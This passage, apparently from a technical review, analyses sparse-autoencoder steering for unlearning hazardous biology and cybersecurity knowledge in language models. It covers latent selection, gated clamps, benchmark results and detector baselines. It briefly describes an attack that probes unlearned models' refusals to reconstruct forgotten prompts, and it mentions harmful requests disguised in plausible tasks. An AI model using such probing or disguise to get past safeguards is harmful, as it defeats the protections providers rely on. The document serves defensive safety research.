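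The drop in accuracy eventually levels off, partly because accuracy can't fall much below chance unless the model is consistently wrong. Gemma's layers also rescale their input, so once the steering dominates the residual stream, a stronger clamp hardly changes the rescaled state.

Muhamed and colleagues measured such a plateau with their gated clamp. WMDP-Bio accuracy had dropped steeply by the time the clamp coefficient reached −25, and it changed little between −100 and −500. With 10 or 20 latents, filtered MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% throughout, as one would expect if the gate rarely opened on those questions. Once the gate opens, this method clamps every selected latent on every token, so a static clamp may need a coefficient of larger magnitude to reach a plateau.

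Each part of the curve has some direct evidence, but it comes from different models and kinds of steering. The explanations based on answer margins, collapse onto a few tokens and rescaling are inferences. Farrell's sweep of many latents can't show the steep part in detail because it included no clamps between −10 and −50, where much of the change may have happened. A finer sweep that also recorded which questions each clamp affected would show whether utility falls because the clamp damages many prompts slightly or a few badly.

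When Llama was steered to mention the Eiffel Tower, too strong a push made it stop mentioning the tower, so the score for the desired behaviour fell. In suppression experiments, the forgetting score doesn't show when steering is too strong, because a model that has collapsed on biology questions scores about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the same as a model that knows no biology and guesses. Utility scores also stay high if the clamp rarely acts on the retain questions. The experimenter then has to read what the model writes about the suppressed subject to check that it is still coherent.

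## Which latents to steer

The choice of latents largely determines which text a clamp affects. A good latent for suppression is one that makes the model fail on the forget set when changed and is inactive on the retain set. Clamping a latent that fires throughout biology text but has no influence on the answers alters the model's activations further without increasing forgetting. Clamping one that also fires on history questions causes side effects. Testing each of an SAE's 16,000 latents at several strengths would be slow, so researchers first rank them using statistics that are faster to compute.

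### Ranking latents

The simplest statistic is firing frequency, the share of tokens on which a latent's activation is above zero. Farrell and colleagues measured it on a forget set of text related to bioweapons and a retain set of Wikipedia articles. They discarded latents that fired on more than a threshold share of retain tokens, such as 1%, and from the rest chose those that fired most often on the forget set. Muhamed and colleagues repeated the method with thresholds from 0.1% to 100% and found that 1% worked best for biology and 0.5% for computer security.

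Firing frequency ignores how strongly a latent fires and whether the model uses it. Farrell's team also tried attribution, which estimates a latent's influence on the answer to a particular question. They took the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the three wrong ones. If m is this margin and ∇m is its gradient with respect to the residual stream at the steered layer, the attribution of latent i at a token is

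a_i = f_i(h) · (∇m · v_i)

The term in brackets estimates how much the margin changes per unit of the latent's activation. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much setting the latent to zero would lower the margin.

For each question that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders, the team took the 20 latents with the highest attribution and clamped them to −20 to see whether the answer changed. They ignored tokens from the multiple-choice format, such as option letters and line breaks. They then removed latents that caused more than a few errors on 300 unrelated MMLU questions. A final check on web text was useful because 3% to 5% of latents greatly increased loss with almost no extra forgetting.

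The test clamp matters because attribution only linearly estimates the effect of zeroing a latent, while a clamp at −20 also greatly changes the values of weakly firing latents. On the older Gemma 2B, attribution was slightly better than firing frequency at finding latents with few side effects. Attribution requires no forget or retain corpus, but it can overfit to the test questions, so the team also tried choosing latents on some of the questions and testing them on others. They did not determine which method is best.

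Muhamed and colleagues use the mean squared activation instead, measured on each set:

F_i = E_forget[f_i²]

R_i = E_retain[f_i²]

For biology, they kept the latents whose ratio F_i/R_i was in the top 5% (about 800 of 16,000), then chose the 20 of these with the highest F_i.

Their justification starts from Fisher information, which measures how precisely a parameter can be estimated from data. They treat the SAE's decoder as a statistical model that predicts activation vectors with normally distributed errors of variance σ². With the encoder fixed, the average information that one token gives about a latent's decoder direction is (d/σ²) · E[f_i²], where d is the number of dimensions of the residual stream and f_i is the latent's activation. Tokens on which the latent fires strongly therefore reveal more about its direction. But this is information about the SAE's weights, and a direction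 that can be estimated precisely need not matter to the language model.

Under the linear response formula described earlier, the average effect of zeroing a latent on the model's output is proportional to ‖u_i‖² · E[f_i²], where u_i is the change in output per unit of activation. Dividing the effect on the forget set by the effect on the retain set cancels ‖u_i‖², so F_i/R_i compares one latent's influence on the two sets. It doesn't show which of two latents has more influence on either set. The researchers caution that activation size alone need not rank different latents by influence, yet their final sort by F_i uses only activation size.

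Selecting latents by the ratio still worked better than selecting them by firing frequency on Gemma-2-2B. With static clamps of the same strength, it lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 8% more on average, at similar MMLU accuracy.

### An example with three latents

The two rules can easily lead to different choices of latent. Suppose an experimenter is choosing one of three latents, each with a constant activation whenever it fires on a given set.

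| Latent | Firing on forget set | Firing on retain set | F | F/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% of tokens, at 2 | 0.8% of tokens, at 2 | 0.24 | 7.5 |
| B | 2% of tokens, at 8 | 0.1% of tokens, at 3 | 1.28 | 142 |
| C | 10% of tokens, at 5 | 3% of tokens, at 1 | 2.50 | 83 |

The frequency rule with a 1% cut-off discards C and picks A, because A fires on more forget tokens than B. The squared-activation rule, with a minimum ratio of 50, discards A and picks C, because C has the higher F.

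Neither is the most selective choice for a static clamp at −20. Under the linear response formula, the clamp's effect on each set is proportional to how often the latent fires times the square of the distance the clamp moves it.

| Latent | Effect on forget set at −20 | Effect on retain set at −20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| B | 15.7 | 0.5 | 30 |
| C | 62.5 | 13.2 | 4.7 |

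C's ratio falls from 83 to 4.7 because the clamp moves its weak activations on retain text almost as far (21 units) as its strong ones on forget text (25 units). As the clamp gets stronger, each latent's ratio approaches the ratio of its firing frequency on forget text to that on retain text, which is 7.5 for A, 20 for B and 3.3 for C. Mean squared activation is therefore a suitable measure for choosing latents to zero-ablate, while firing frequency is more relevant for a strong static clamp.

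The second table assumes that the outputs are equally sensitive to all three latents. If they were twice as sensitive to B, its effects would quadruple. B would then suppress about as much as C, with less than a sixth of the effect on retain text. This difference doesn't show up in activations alone, but it does in attribution, which includes the gradient.

### Choosing latents by their descriptions

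Researchers can choose latents by their written labels, without any forget or retain text. Muhamed and colleagues searched Neuronpedia for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the top 20 latents for each. With a gate, these latents gave better results than RMU or static clamping. The team did not test the same latents without the gate, so the gate may account for much of the improvement.

The latents' labels are broad. The biology ones cover subjects such as cellular processes, gene expression and laboratory procedures. One is about microorganisms, but none is about viruses, toxins or weapons. The cybersecurity list includes a latent for national security and several for technology in general. Clamping general biology latents lowered the utility score only slightly because the test's MMLU subjects did not include biology.

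A latent's label is also a weak guide to what steering the latent does. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs of five types on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each latent, then use the description to predict which other texts would activate it. They scored usefulness by adding latents' decoder directions to the residual stream and having a language model judge whether the answers contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and were fluent.

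The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs would steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On Gemma-2-2B alone the correlation was 0.22, which is compatible with zero. It was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active latents per token.

Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by 53% on average over the best earlier output-based method, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. Testing what a latent does therefore seems a better guide than its label. However, the correlations were calculated across whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the best-labelled latents within one SAE steer better than the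 others. The experiment also added concepts instead of suppressing them. For suppression, a large effect on the output isn't enough, because a latent that disrupts every subject also has a large effect.

Better labels may close part of the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents by matching them to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent scored well if it fired often in posts with a tag and rarely in posts without it, which is close to the definition of selectivity. They also required each latent to have a minimum effect on the model's output. Steering with these latents worked almost as well as a fine-tuning baseline, but not as well as prompting the model. They too used steering to add topics, not suppress them, but the same matching could look for latents that fire often in text about dangerous pathogens and rarely in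 other biology text.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether statistics computed before steering can identify latents that steer with few side effects. The study covered 300 latents in each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added one unit of each latent's decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently the output logits change in the same direction across passages. Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

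The predictors included crowding, which measures how closely a latent's decoder direction lines up with those of its nearest neighbours. Others measured which latents fire together and how strongly a latent's direction affects the output logits directly.

A regression on these statistics predicted the side effects better than firing frequency did in all four models. On latents held out from the regression, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured values was higher by 0.45 in Llama, 0.42 in Pythia, 0.39 in GPT-2 Small and 0.19 in Gemma-2-2B. The best single predictor was crowding in GPT-2 Small, the direct effect on the logits in Llama and the length of the encoder's vector in Gemma, so a rule of thumb from one model may fail in another.

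Duan then used the predictions to pick clean and messy latents and steered both groups on new text. In GPT-2 Small, the clean group had better stability and less collateral spread than the messy group. In Llama, the clean group had 26% less collateral spread but no clear advantage in stability. In Gemma-2-2B, its collateral spread was only 4% lower, and its stability was slightly worse, although that difference could be due to chance. Most of the biology experiments use Gemma-2-2B, so the method offers little help for them so far.

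A one-unit push is also tiny compared with the clamps used for suppression. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the push is less than 1% of the length of the average activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, the advantage in collateral spread weakened when Duan doubled the push to two units, so the predictions may not hold at a clamp of −200. If they do, they would complement a retain cut-off, which limits how often a clamp acts on harmless text, because Duan's statistics would help predict the damage each time it acts.

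### Dictionary width, layer and type of SAE

A selection rule can find selective latents only if the SAE has them. Wider SAEs have more latents, so they might have more specific ones. To test this, Hatua and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on the invented authors in TOFU. They trained separate ReLU SAEs across the models' layers, with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents each. For each of 19 authors, they damped the latents with the largest difference in mean activation between that author and the others. The table gives the selectivity ratio (the rise in forget loss divided by the rise in retain loss), averaged over all layers.

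| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

The ratio was much higher with wider dictionaries in the two larger models and slightly lower in GPT-2 Small. The gain in GPT-2 Medium is uncertain because it disappears when the ratio is calculated from median perplexities instead.

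To look for an explanation, the team measured overlap, the number of latents active on both sets divided by the number active on either. As the dictionary grew from 4K to 64K, overlap among the 2,048 latents with the largest difference in mean activation fell from 0.90 to 0.47 in GPT-2 Large and from 0.91 to 0.74 in Llama, but rose from 0.89 to nearly 1 in GPT-2 Small. These results fit the idea that wide dictionaries help by giving the forget set its own latents.

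But overlap doesn't track the ratio closely. Overlap fell most in GPT-2 Medium, from 0.97 to 0.46, yet the ratio there improved little if at all. In Llama, overlap and the ratio both rose between 4K and 16K. The overlap measure is also crude, because it counts a latent as active on a set even if its average activation there is tiny.

A bigger problem is that Hatua's team does not seem to have added the reconstruction error back, so inserting the SAE could raise both losses before any damping. The team trained the SAEs only on text about authors the model was meant to remember, so the SAEs may reconstruct text about the other authors less well. That would push the ratio above 1 even with no latents damped. A wider SAE could widen this gap by fitting text about the remembered authors more closely. Running the model with the SAE inserted and nothing damped would measure this effect, but the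 paper reports no such run.

The wider SAEs may also have been less sparse, with more active latents per token. The training penalty was a weight multiplied by the average activation over all latents, so each unit of activation added less to the penalty in a larger dictionary. Between 4K and 64K latents, this contribution fell by a factor of 16 for Llama and 256 for the GPT-2 models, where the weight also shrank as the dictionary grew.

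In Llama, damping with the 64K dictionary gave the higher ratio but also raised median perplexity on the retain set by 23.8, compared with 3.0 for the 4K dictionary. Hatua and colleagues used a single damping strength, so their results don't show which dictionary would cause more forgetting at the same retain loss.

Evidence from other SAEs suggests that extra width can also make it harder to choose which latents to steer. Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, but most SAE types separated concepts less well. They suggest that a broad latent splits into several narrow ones as the dictionary grows. Specific latents can also absorb part of a general one, so that a latent for words beginning with S fails to fire on a few of them. Clamping a general virus latent could likewise miss particular viruses that have their own latents.

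Hatua and colleagues found that the choice of layer made a large difference, but they saw no trend across models. In tests of Gemma Scope, Karvonen and colleagues found that unlearning worked best at earlier layers and was close to zero at the latest layer tested, whatever the autoencoder's width, in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In spelling tests, they observed that changing a word's latents has no effect in late layers, because the model has already moved the information to the final token. Something similar may happen with biology questions. Hatua's team measured loss across whole passages instead of a single answer at the end, which could explain why they did not find that earlier layers worked better.

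The type of SAE seems to matter less for unlearning than for other tasks. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types and found that the basic ReLU design did worse than the others on five of eight measures, but about as well on unlearning. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific latents together, led on several measures of how well an SAE separates concepts, but the paper reports no such lead in unlearning. This is probably because clamping a few important latents can change a model's answers even when the knowledge is spread over many others. Success at unlearning is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has isolated a subject.

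### Knowledge that shares latents with harmless biology

Dangerous virology involves the same cells, genes and laboratory methods as medicine, so few latents may respond to it alone. The usual retain set can hide this problem because it contains little biology. Suppose the retain set is a sample of Wikipedia in which 2% of tokens come from biology articles, and a latent fires on 40% of those tokens and on no others. Its frequency on the whole retain set is 0.8%, below the 1% cut-off. If it also fires on 40% of hazardous text, at the same strength, it would rank near the top by frequency and have a squared-activation ratio of 50. But clamping it would affect harmless biology as often as hazardous biology.

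Using harmless biology as the retain set would reveal such a latent, because its frequency there would be 40% and its ratio would be 1. The remaining latents might then be too few or too weak to suppress the hazardous knowledge. If every latent fired equally often and equally strongly on hazardous and harmless biology, a static clamp of any strength would shift the model's activations equally on both. Hazardous answers would then change more than harmless ones only if they happened to be easier to change.

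Suppression is more likely to work when hazardous and harmless text share only some of their latents. If hazardous text activates even one latent that harmless text does not, a strong negative clamp on that latent could cancel the signal from the shared latents, or disrupt the later layers, without affecting harmless text. This could work even if the latent did not carry most of the knowledge. But suppression would fail on any hazardous question that did not activate the latent, however strong the clamp.

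Selecting latents can work even when the texts to forget and retain are closely related. Muhamed and colleagues used a gate and 20 latents chosen by squared activation to suppress most of what Gemma-2-2B had learned from the Harry Potter books, without lowering its score on questions about a Harry Potter fan wiki. The latents may have responded partly to the difference in style between novels and encyclopedia articles, which would be less useful for separating hazardous from harmless questions in the same format.

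All these rules also score latents one at a time. A latent for viruses and a latent for aerosols might each fire often in harmless text but rarely fire together except in text about spreading disease. A retain cut-off would discard both, and a static clamp on either would act whether or not the other was active. To use the combination, a method must test the whole prompt before clamping any latent.

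## Steering only when the prompt concerns the subject

A static clamp acts wherever a chosen latent fires, so a biology clamp changes a few tokens of a history question that mentions an epidemic. Muhamed and colleagues designed their gated clamp, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), to avoid this. DSG measures what share of the prompt's tokens activate the chosen latents. If the share is high, it clamps every chosen latent on every token; otherwise, the model runs unmodified.

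### How the gate works

For a prompt x of T tokens, the gate computes the share of tokens on which at least one chosen latent fires:

ρ(x) = (1/T) · Σ_t 1[f_j(h_t) > 0 for some chosen latent j]

The bracket equals 1 for a token where the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The experimenter sets the threshold τ to the 95th percentile of ρ across passages in the retain set, here Wikipedia text. If ρ(x) > τ, DSG sets f'_j = −c for every chosen latent on every token, including tokens where none of them fires.

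Suppose, with invented numbers, that τ is 0.20 and that 20 latents are chosen for biology. The question about captive bats, with its options, has 100 tokens, and at least one of these latents fires on 35 of them. Then ρ is 0.35, which exceeds τ, so DSG sets all 20 latents to −c on all 100 tokens, a total of 2,000 activations. A static clamp would change only the latents already firing on those 35 tokens. In a history question of the same length, the latents might fire only on four tokens about an epidemic. Then ρ is 0.04 and DSG changes nothing, while a static clamp would still change the latents firing on those four tokens.

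The gate doesn't depend on which latents fire. A prompt with 20 tokens about viruses gets the same ρ as a prompt of equal length with 10 tokens about viruses and 10 about aerosols. DSG therefore can't single out a dangerous combination of two harmless subjects, even though it uses the whole prompt.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried counting the tokens instead of taking their share. For each statistic, they measured the total variation distance between its distributions on two datasets, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Wikipedia text and MMLU questions are both harmless, so their distributions should be close. The distance between them was 0.38 for the share and 0.88 for the count. The distributions for Wikipedia text and WMDP-Bio questions should be far apart, and the distance was 0.90 for the share and 0.41 for the count. The count probably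 did worse because it depends directly on the length of the text.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Muhamed and colleagues prove that thresholding ρ is the best possible test under one assumption. For a given rate of false alarms on retain text, no other test catches more forget text. The assumption concerns the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a prompt is in the forget distribution p_F than in the retain distribution p_R:

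p_F(x) / p_R(x) = g(ρ(x))

Here g can be any nondecreasing function. The proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. Let k = g(τ). Every prompt above the threshold is at least k times as probable in the forget distribution as in the retain distribution, and every prompt below it is at most k times as probable. A different test with the same false-alarm rate must flag some prompts below the threshold in place of some above it. For each unit of false alarms exchanged, it loses at least k units of correct detections and gains at most k, so its detection rate can't be higher.

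The assumption is strong because it requires ρ to capture everything in a prompt that helps distinguish the two kinds of text, so that which latents fire, how strongly they fire and how long the prompt is add nothing. Prompt length alone can violate this assumption. Suppose tokens are independent, and a chosen latent fires on 10% of retain tokens and 40% of forget tokens. A prompt with 3 firing tokens out of 10 is then about 4 times as probable in the forget distribution as in the retain distribution. A prompt with 30 out of 100 has the same ρ but is about 540,000 times as probable. A test that also used length would do better than a fixed threshold on ρ.

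Muhamed and colleagues point out that the assumption is stronger than the observation that ρ tends to be higher on forget text. They also note that the 95th percentile of a sample only estimates the true threshold, and that false-alarm rates on other kinds of text must be measured separately. The theorem is about detection, so it doesn't describe what the clamp does once the gate opens.

Another theorem compares DSG with a static clamp on the same latents. Suppose the gate excludes some retain prompts on which a latent fires, but no forget prompts on which one fires. DSG then acts on as many forget prompts as the clamp and on fewer retain prompts. This comparison measures only how many prompts each method changes, not how much damage it does. On a harmless prompt that opens the gate, DSG changes every token, so it may do much more harm than a static clamp.

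### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with an SAE at layer 3. The table gives each method's lowest WMDP accuracy among settings that kept at least 99% of filtered MMLU accuracy. The unmodified model scores 100% on every test because of the 24-ordering filter.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU after biology unlearning | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU after security unlearning |
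|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 29.64% | 99.34% | 26.74% | 99.73% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 88.00% | 99.19% |
| SCRUB | 94.97% | 99.35% | 97.82% | 99.46% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 97.95% | 99.35% | 96.36% | 100.00% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.44% | 99.35% | 98.91% | 99.46% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 99.44% | 99.68% | 98.91% | 99.19% |

DSG used 20 latents for biology and 30 for computer security, with a clamp of −500 for both. It also suppressed far more knowledge than static clamping, whose best scores under the same limit were above 50%. The last four methods in the table change the model's weights and left nearly all the knowledge in place, but the 99% limit excludes any stronger setting that would have reduced utility further. The team tried 48 combinations of settings for DSG and up to 280 for RMU, so a larger search doesn't explain DSG's lead over RMU.

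The scores give a rough idea of how often the gate opened. If the clamp makes the model guess whenever the gate opens, the gate opened on about 94% of the biology questions, because (100 − 29.64)/75 = 0.94. By the same calculation, it opened on about 98% of the security questions but only 0.9% of the MMLU questions in the biology test.

The MUSE benchmark is harder because its forget and retain texts are closely related. In the Harry Potter half, DSG lowered the score on questions about the books from 33.90 to 1.79, but word-for-word recall of the books fell by only 45%. The score on the fan wiki, which the model should still know, rose from 35.28 to 37.10.

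In the other half, the forget and retain sets are both BBC news articles. DSG removed nearly all the measured knowledge of the forget articles and lowered the score on the retain articles only from 26.78 to 25.65. This is surprising, since the two sets should differ mainly in the people and events they cover. The 20 selected latents may respond to those differences, but the paper doesn't report how often the gate opened on each set. The team had lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile to catch more of the forget articles, and at that threshold about 10% of retain text opens the gate.

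DSG did less well on MUSE's privacy measure, which reflects whether an outsider can tell that a text was in the training data. The ideal range is −5% to 5%. DSG scored 12% on news and −23% on books, while RMU scored 75% and −98%.

DSG adds little delay. On one graphics processor, reading 256 tokens took 7.3% longer than with the unmodified model, and reading 512 or 1,024 tokens took 3.6% longer. Static clamping added between 2.5% and 7.0%, so most of the delay comes from running the SAE, not from the gate.

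### Why strength stops mattering

With 10 or 20 latents, DSG's scores barely change between clamps of −100 and −500. MMLU accuracy stays stable because few MMLU questions seem to open the gate, and a stronger clamp doesn't increase that number.

WMDP accuracy stays stable because the clamp already shifts the residual stream by far more than the stream's own norm. Suppose the 20 decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A clamp of −c then shifts every token by at least √20 · c, or about 4.5c. At −500 the shift is at least 2,236 units, while the residual-stream norm at layer 3 is roughly 76, as extrapolated earlier from layer 12. Assuming the shift is also perpendicular to the original content, the next table shows how much of that content remains when later layers rescale the vector.

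| Clamp | Minimum shift of each token | Multiple of the original norm | Original content left after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 45 | 0.6 | 86% |
| −25 | 112 | 1.5 | 56% |
| −100 | 447 | 5.9 | 17% |
| −500 | 2,236 | 29 | 3% |

At −100, the push makes up 98.6% of the rescaled vector's length, and at −500 it makes up 99.9%. The table is also consistent with the steep drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy that Muhamed and colleagues observed by −25. The norm of 76 is only an estimate, but if the true value were twice as large, the push would still make up about 95% of the length at −100. Latents for related subjects probably have overlapping directions, which would make the shift larger.

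The clamp also adds almost the same vector to every token. If two tokens start with perpendicular vectors of length 76, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.97 with a clamp of −100 and to 0.999 with a clamp of −500. Later layers then have very little information to tell words apart. Even so, the model can't do worse than chance unless it becomes consistently wrong.

### Cutting a pathway or disrupting the model

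These figures suggest that DSG may use the latents to detect biology, and that clamping them then prevents the rest of the model from processing the prompt properly. If so, the clamp doesn't have to act specifically on biology knowledge, and it would also ruin a sum or a translation in the same prompt.

Muhamed and colleagues interpret the method causally, treating the latents as mediators, or steps through which the forget data influences the model's output. They write the clamp as do(f_j = −c), the standard notation for forcing a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes, and describe it as selectively severing the causal pathway. Their selection rule supports this view because it picks latents with a large influence on forget text relative to retain text. Farrell's team had also found that random directions suppressed less biology knowledge than the original ones in Gemma-2-2B,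 so direction mattered at the moderate strengths tested.

However, setting a latent to any constant, including zero, stops it from carrying information about the prompt, so severing a pathway doesn't require a large negative value. If severing were enough, zeroing the latents on every token should work as well as clamping them to −500. Any further effect of −500 must come from the 2,236-unit vector it adds, which also affects the information carried by all the other latents and by the reconstruction error. The linear response formula behind the selection rule doesn't cover negative values, so it doesn't support treating −500 as a precise cut.

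The flat response to strength is limited evidence of disruption, because a clamp that first cancelled a signal about biology and then pushed it far below zero could also leave the model unable to answer across a wide range of strengths. A better test would keep the gate and replace the 20 decoder directions with random ones. Muhamed and colleagues varied the clamp strength, the number of latents, both thresholds and the gate's statistic, but not the directions. Another simple test would be to ask the model an unrelated question inside a biology prompt. If the clamp suppresses only the biology signal, the model should still answer correctly.

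Some methods explicitly combine a detector with a disruptor. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) trains a classifier to recognise prompts about the unwanted subject, then corrupts the embeddings of those prompts before the model processes them. It does not claim that the corrupted values represent the subject.

### A detector that refuses

If most of DSG's benefit comes from the gate, a provider could replace the clamp with a fixed refusal. No published experiment seems to have tested this. Every method Muhamed's team compared with DSG either clamps latents or changes weights.

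Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test a year earlier, in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. For WMDP, they had Llama-2-7B judge whether each question would suit a general college exam. If it judged that a question would not, they told the main model to give a random incorrect answer. This lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 63.7% to 47.5%, compared with 31.2% for RMU. But the filter preserved more knowledge of virology, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 48.2% with the filter and to 25.9% with RMU. The filter was a generic prompt with no examples from the forget set, so a detector calibrated on hazardous biology might catch many more questions.

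A trained detector did much better on TOFU's invented authors. Thaker and colleagues added a small classifier to a frozen Llama-2-7B and used it to screen the main model's answers. It blocked 97% to 99% of answers about the authors to be forgotten, and the model still answered 93% to 99% of the other questions correctly. Searching for the authors' names worked about as well, since nearly every question contains exactly one name. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work on a diffuse subject such as biology.

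Later work has used similar detectors. *GUARD* (2025) trains a classifier on the model's activations, averaged over the prompt, which are close to the input to DSG's gate. *ICCU* (2026) uses the prompted filter as a baseline on TOFU and WMDP, and the trained classifier as a baseline on TOFU.

DSG and a refusing detector could score almost the same on multiple-choice tests. If the gate opened on 94% of the biology questions, and the system answered those at random and the rest correctly, its expected accuracy would be 6% + 0.94 × 25%, or 29.5%, which is almost exactly DSG's score. Its loss of accuracy on MMLU would also match DSG's, because the same harmless questions would open the gate. DSG's scores are therefore good evidence that its latents detect the subject, but they don't show that the clamp does anything more than picking a random letter would.

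In free text, users can tell from a refusal what happened, whereas a disrupted model may produce nonsense or a confident error. But a distinctive refusal reveals what a provider has tried to hide. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that probes a model for unusual refusals and uses them to reconstruct up to 95% of the forgotten prompts. Gibberish that appears only on one subject could give an attacker the same kind of clue.

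### Using different latents to detect and to steer

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* presents two methods that also make the clamp conditional, but neither measures the share of tokens. The researchers used the base version of Gemma-2-2B with an SAE at layer 7. They selected latents that fired often on hazardous biology and almost never on harmless biology, with a cut-off as low as 0.01% of tokens.

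Their first method, Clamp Prime, is a static clamp that acts only when a latent exceeds a cut-off slightly above zero. The researchers introduced it because they found that few latents were exactly zero, so the usual cut-off of zero would trigger the clamp too often. That finding is hard to reconcile with the JumpReLU SAE they used, which sets nearly all latents to exactly zero on any given token. They may have measured the values before the SAE applied its thresholds. Any nonzero JumpReLU latent is also at least as large as its learned threshold, so raising the clamp's cut-off slightly above zero changes nothing unless the cut-off exceeds that threshold.

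The second method, the Refusal Clamp, clamps one refusal latent when biology latents activate. It suppressed slightly more biology knowledge than Clamp Prime, which suggests that an experimenter can detect a subject with some latents and steer others. Because the clamp sets the refusal latent to a negative value, the method doesn't test whether detecting a subject can be used to make the model refuse.

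*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) steers a model to refuse harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks, such as a film script that needs a working recipe for arson. The model first writes the start of an answer without steering, which the user never sees, and the method estimates which latents contributed most to that text. While the model writes its real answer, the method sets those latents to zero and, for the first eight tokens, adds to the activations of latents linked with refusal. It steers only when the average latent activations on the prompt are similar enough to a pattern learned from harmful and harmless examples.

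The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B-Base. The harmful-answer and refusal rates are for disguised harmful prompts. Over-refusal is the share of closely matched safe prompts that the model refused.

| Version | Harmful answers | Refusals | MMLU-Pro | MT-Bench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90.3% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 7.25 | 3.67% |
| REINS on every prompt | 26.3% | 63.7% | 45.4% | 3.15 | 22.33% |
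| REINS with the gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 49.9% | 7.22 | 4.67% |

The gate removed nearly all the side effects and barely changed the results on harmful prompts. Lamsiyah and colleagues classify REINS as a composite controller because it combines suppression, refusal and a gate. They caution that such a method can outperform static steering even if its latents don't represent concepts any better.

Ding and colleagues didn't include a baseline that simply refuses whenever the gate opens, but their published figures allow an estimate. The gate opened on 99.3% of the harmful prompts, so this baseline would have refused at least 99.3% of them, compared with 62.7% for the full method, and given harmful answers to fewer than 1%, compared with 26.7%. The gate also opened on 4.33% of the safe prompts, so over-refusal could have risen to 8.0%, compared with 4.67% for the full method. With steering,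 most of the safe prompts that opened the gate by mistake still got a normal answer.

The gate may work less well on other text, because the team calibrated it on two thirds of the prompts and tested it on the rest, all from the same generation process. In the published examples, the harmful prompts are long task descriptions and the safe ones are mostly short questions, so the gate could be detecting the form of a request as well as its purpose.

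A study of image generators more directly compares using latents to detect with using them to control. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to stop these models from drawing chosen objects. They used the latents of four existing SAE systems to find the image patches that contained the object. They then either steered those latents by a negative multiple or left them unchanged and replaced the detected patches' activations with activations from other patches in the same image.

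Steering pushed between 19% and 84% of activation values outside their original range, depending on the system. A vision model detected visible artefacts in 43% to 61% of the steered images, but in 8% to 22.5% of those with replaced patches. People compared the two versions for one system, and when they had a preference, they chose the replaced patches 95.5% of the time. Replacement removed the object slightly less often than steering in two systems, much more often in a third and about equally often in the fourth, where neither worked well. Cassano and colleagues conclude that latents that detect a concept well aren't necessarily good for controlling it.

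The finding fits DSG's large shifts in activations, but it may not fully apply to language models. An image of a horse usually has background that can be copied over the horse, but a sentence about viruses has no spare tokens that could replace the important ones without changing its meaning. SAE latents also may not be the best detectors. Cassano and colleagues cite AxBench, a language-model benchmark on which supervised methods beat ordinary SAEs at both detection and steering.

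### When the gate makes mistakes

Harmless prompts will sometimes trigger the clamp, because the threshold allows this on 5% of retain text. In Wikipedia text, the passages that trigger it are probably mostly about biology and medicine. A static clamp would change some of their tokens, but DSG at −500 changes every token, enough to make the answer useless. The MMLU subjects in the biology test included no biology, so the results don't show how often a student's question about cell division would trigger the clamp. Setting the threshold on harmless biology text instead of general Wikipedia text would protect such questions, but more of the hazardous questions would then fall below it.

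Short harmless prompts are more likely to exceed the threshold by chance. If tokens are independent and a chosen latent fires on 10% of harmless tokens, a 100-token prompt has less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0.20. The chance is 7% for a 10-token prompt and 34% for a 4-token prompt, where a single firing is enough. Real tokens aren't independent, but ρ will still vary more in short prompts. A threshold that depended on prompt length would reduce this problem.

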